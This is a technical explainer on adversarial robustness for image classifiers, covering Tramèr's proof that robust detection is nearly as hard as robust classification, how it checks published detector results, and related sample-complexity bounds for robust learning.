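Theory does not rule out a robust detector, but it shows that building one is about as hard as building a robust classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a classifier and detector that together withstand every attack up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack up to ε/2 without rejecting any inputs. The new classifier may be far too slow to run, but the proof gives a way to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible.

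### Turning a detector into a classifier

A classifier and its detector can be treated as one system that either names a class or rejects the image. The system is robust for a clean image x up to distance ε if it names the correct class for x and either rejects or correctly classifies every other image within ε of x. A system that rejects everything fails the first condition.

The new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

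1. Run the system on x̂. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any picture x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the system accepts, and return the class it names for x′.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the system accepts x̂, it names the correct class, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different picture x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far that picture can be from x:

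d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system is robust up to ε, so it assigns the correct class to every picture it accepts within that distance. The new classifier therefore returns the correct class.

For example, suppose pictures are points on a line, with a frog at 0 and a ship at 10. The system answers "frog" from −1 to 1 and "ship" from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust for both pictures up to ε = 8. If an attacker moves the frog to 4, the system rejects it. The new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and answers "frog".

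No classifier could do much better on this line. The point 5 is equally far from the frog and the ship, so if an attacker may move either of them by 5, any label for that point is wrong for one of them. A system that can reject inputs can reject the point without identifying which of them it came from. Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same property. If 000 and 111 are the only valid messages, a receiver can detect two flipped digits but correct only one.

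### Adding error rates

Real systems are not robust for every picture. Suppose the system above wrongly answers "ship" at 7. The search around 4 might then return "ship" for an attacked frog. But 7 is within 8 of the frog, so the system was already not robust for the frog at ε = 8. In general, whenever the new classifier fails on a picture at ε/2, the system fails on that picture at ε. If the system fails on 30% of pictures at ε, the new classifier fails on at most 30% at ε/2. Rejecting a clean picture counts as a failure of the system, because the search might then find nothing.

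Papers on detectors seldom report this failure rate, so Tramèr uses an upper limit:

failure rate ≤ false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate on clean pictures

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20% and missed 19% of adaptive attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 4.0, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. These three rates add up to 44%, which implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% accuracy against attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 10%.

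He also proves the converse, by turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a system that rejects any input with a differently classified picture within ε/2. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the halfway point is within ε/2 of both x and the attacked picture, and the classifier labels it correctly. The system therefore either gives the attacked picture that same label or rejects it. It also rejects clean pictures for which the classifier is not robust. This argument needs a halfway point, which always exists for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but may not for a learned distance such as LPIPS. The main proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it covers LPIPS too.

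### Checking published results

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table shows some of his comparisons as percentages.

| Pictures | Detector's attack limit ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier then known at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2, 8.9 | at least 74 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75 | 30 |
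| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 80 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66 | 79 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76 | 30 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | at least 30 | 55 |

The MNIST result is not credible, because 8.9 is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another. Most of the 14 papers had tested only oblivious attacks, and Tramèr suspects that the adaptive attacks in the others were too weak. Stronger attacks later broke several of these detectors.

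The factor of two fits the results well when robustness is mathematically guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% robustness at a distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. When both distances were doubled, the detector reached 32% and the classifier 33%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best results from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers tested with AutoAttack. The ranking's newest entries date from 2024.

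| Pictures | Best robust accuracy (%) | Classifier's attack limit | Compare with detectors tested at |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.28 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16/255 |
| ImageNet | 62.12 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8/255 |

For example, if an ImageNet detector implied a classifier with 80% accuracy at 4/255, that classifier would beat the best existing one by almost 18 points, so the claim would need very strong evidence. Most CIFAR-10 detectors use a limit of 8/255, so the comparison requires a classifier's accuracy at 4/255, which this ranking does not give. For the top CIFAR-10 classifier, that figure must be between 75.28%, its accuracy at 8/255, and 93.6%, its accuracy on clean pictures.

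The verifier from Vashagh and Razavi-Far passes this check easily. On CIFAR-10, its false-positive rate (5.6%), its bypass rate under PGD (57.2%) and its classifier's error rate (7.0%) add up to 69.8%, which implies only about 30% accuracy at 4/255. The result therefore requires no breakthrough, although passing the check doesn't prove that the attacks were strong enough.

SimCat's result against adaptive attacks can't be checked this way, because Moayeri and Feizi give neither the false-positive rate nor the protected classifier's accuracy.

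Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used the converse to build a defence in *Two Heads are Better than One*. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier rejected any input if PGD could change its predicted label with a small further perturbation. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44.8% to 63.4%. In another of their tests, though, an adversarially trained classifier with rejection scored only 45.8% under an attack with the same objective, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

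Palumbo and colleagues' full method, which also trains on the unlabelled test pictures, reached 73.9%. They note that this is below a "theoretical upper bound" of 79%. That figure was the best accuracy known at a perturbation size of 4/255 when Tramèr wrote, so a better classifier would raise it. Tramèr's proof also assumes a fixed system, whereas their method changes with the pictures it receives.

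### What the proof leaves open

The search could take an impossibly long time. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by at most 4 brightness levels, each can take up to nine values, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to try. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust at half the distance.

Tramèr doubts that a lack of computing power is the main obstacle to robustness. Models trained adversarially can already fit attacked versions of the whole CIFAR-10 training set but do much worse on new pictures, which suggests a shortage of data. This argument is empirical, and he acknowledges he does not know whether slow classifiers could be much more robust.

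Later theory gives some reason to think that computation matters. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, which have many acceptable outputs, it constructs a case in which a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect the attacks. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025; revised October 2026) proves that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be stronger than any fixed published model. Both constructions rely on cryptographic assumptions, so they show what is possible in principle but provide little evidence about photographs.

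In a related problem, detection can be much faster than learning. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Its detector needs no training examples and rejects any input that the tree classifies only after too many questions. A random input has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular endpoint 20 questions deep, so rejecting such inputs causes few false alarms. This relies on the defender being able to inspect the tree and on clean inputs being uniformly random.

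The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that this excludes adversarial patches if one measures them by the area they alter. For instance, two small patches in opposite corners do not combine into one patch of twice the size.

The theorem also doesn't limit the detection of oblivious attacks, because it concerns every picture within ε and an oblivious attack produces only some of them. For example, a detector could catch every PGD picture by recognising a trace that PGD leaves, and this would imply nothing about robust classification.

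### What do few examples add to the difficulty?

Tramèr's construction needs no extra training data, so a system with a detector needs at least as many examples to be robust at a given distance as a classifier alone needs at half that distance. This number includes all the data behind the system, such as the pictures used to train the classifier and the encoder. The theorem therefore doesn't show that five attacked pictures are too few for a detector built on a network already trained on more than a million photographs.

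Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, show how much more data robust learning can require than ordinary learning. In a simple version of their model, each picture consists of D numbers, and each number is the picture's class label (+1 or −1) plus zero-mean random noise. A linear classifier gets its weights w by multiplying each training picture by its label and averaging the results. It classifies a new picture x by the sign of w · x.

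With a suitable amount of noise, one example is enough to classify 99% of clean pictures correctly. To withstand a change of ε to each of a picture's D numbers, any learning method needs roughly ε²√D examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The difference comes from noise in the weights, whose effects mostly cancel out on clean pictures. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that these effects add up.

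Suppose D is 10,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker may change each number by 0.5. For pictures in the +1 class, a positive score is correct.

| Training examples | Average score, clean | Average score, attacked | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | −10,300 | 2,600 | almost 0% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 200 | 1,200 | about 56% |
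| 25 | 10,000 | 4,200 | 700 | almost 100% |

All three rules classify nearly every clean picture correctly, so an ordinary test would not reveal the difference between them. SimCat's linear rule may have a similar weakness, because weights fitted to a few pictures will partly reflect chance features of those pictures. An attacker who knows the weights can exploit those features.

Rejecting inputs helps only a limited amount in this model. A detector robust at ε implies a classifier robust at ε/2, which needs about (ε/2)²√D examples, a quarter as many as a classifier robust at ε.

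The need for extra data also depends on the kind of picture. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every number is either −1 or +1. Rounding each input number to the nearer value removes small changes, so one example is again enough. MNIST is close to this case because its pixels are mostly black or white. A good encoder might do something similar for photographs, but the original SimCat caught only 39% of evasive pictures, so its encoder evidently does not solve the problem.

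Other results bound the number of examples that is enough for any distribution of pictures. The bounds depend on the VC dimension, V, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that robust learning is possible whenever V is finite, but their bound could grow exponentially with V. Two 2026 papers, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri), independently reduced the bound to about V divided by the acceptable error rate, if some classifier in the family is perfectly robust. Ordinary learning needs the same number of examples in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

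Both methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and let them vote. Suppose an attacker can fool each of ten classifiers about a picture of a frog, but needs a different altered version of the picture for each one. None of the ten is robust on this picture, but nine of them classify any given version correctly, so the vote is always correct. This approach can still require a lot of computation. Montasser proves that for some families of classifiers, any method that relies on a robust trainer in this way must call it exponentially many times in V, however many examples it has.

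These results don't contradict those of Schmidt and colleagues. In their model, ordinary learning needs one example, far fewer than in the worst case. Robust learning needs more, but still fewer than in the worst case.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's worst-case guarantee is too weak to help with few-shot detection. They leave out each training picture in turn, train on the rest and test the vote on every allowed change to the missing picture. They prove that the vote fails for at most 60V pictures, however large the training set. A two-class linear classifier on SimCat's embeddings has a V of up to 2,049, so the limit could be as high as 122,940 failures. With a limit that high, the vote could fail on every picture in a smaller training set without exceeding it.
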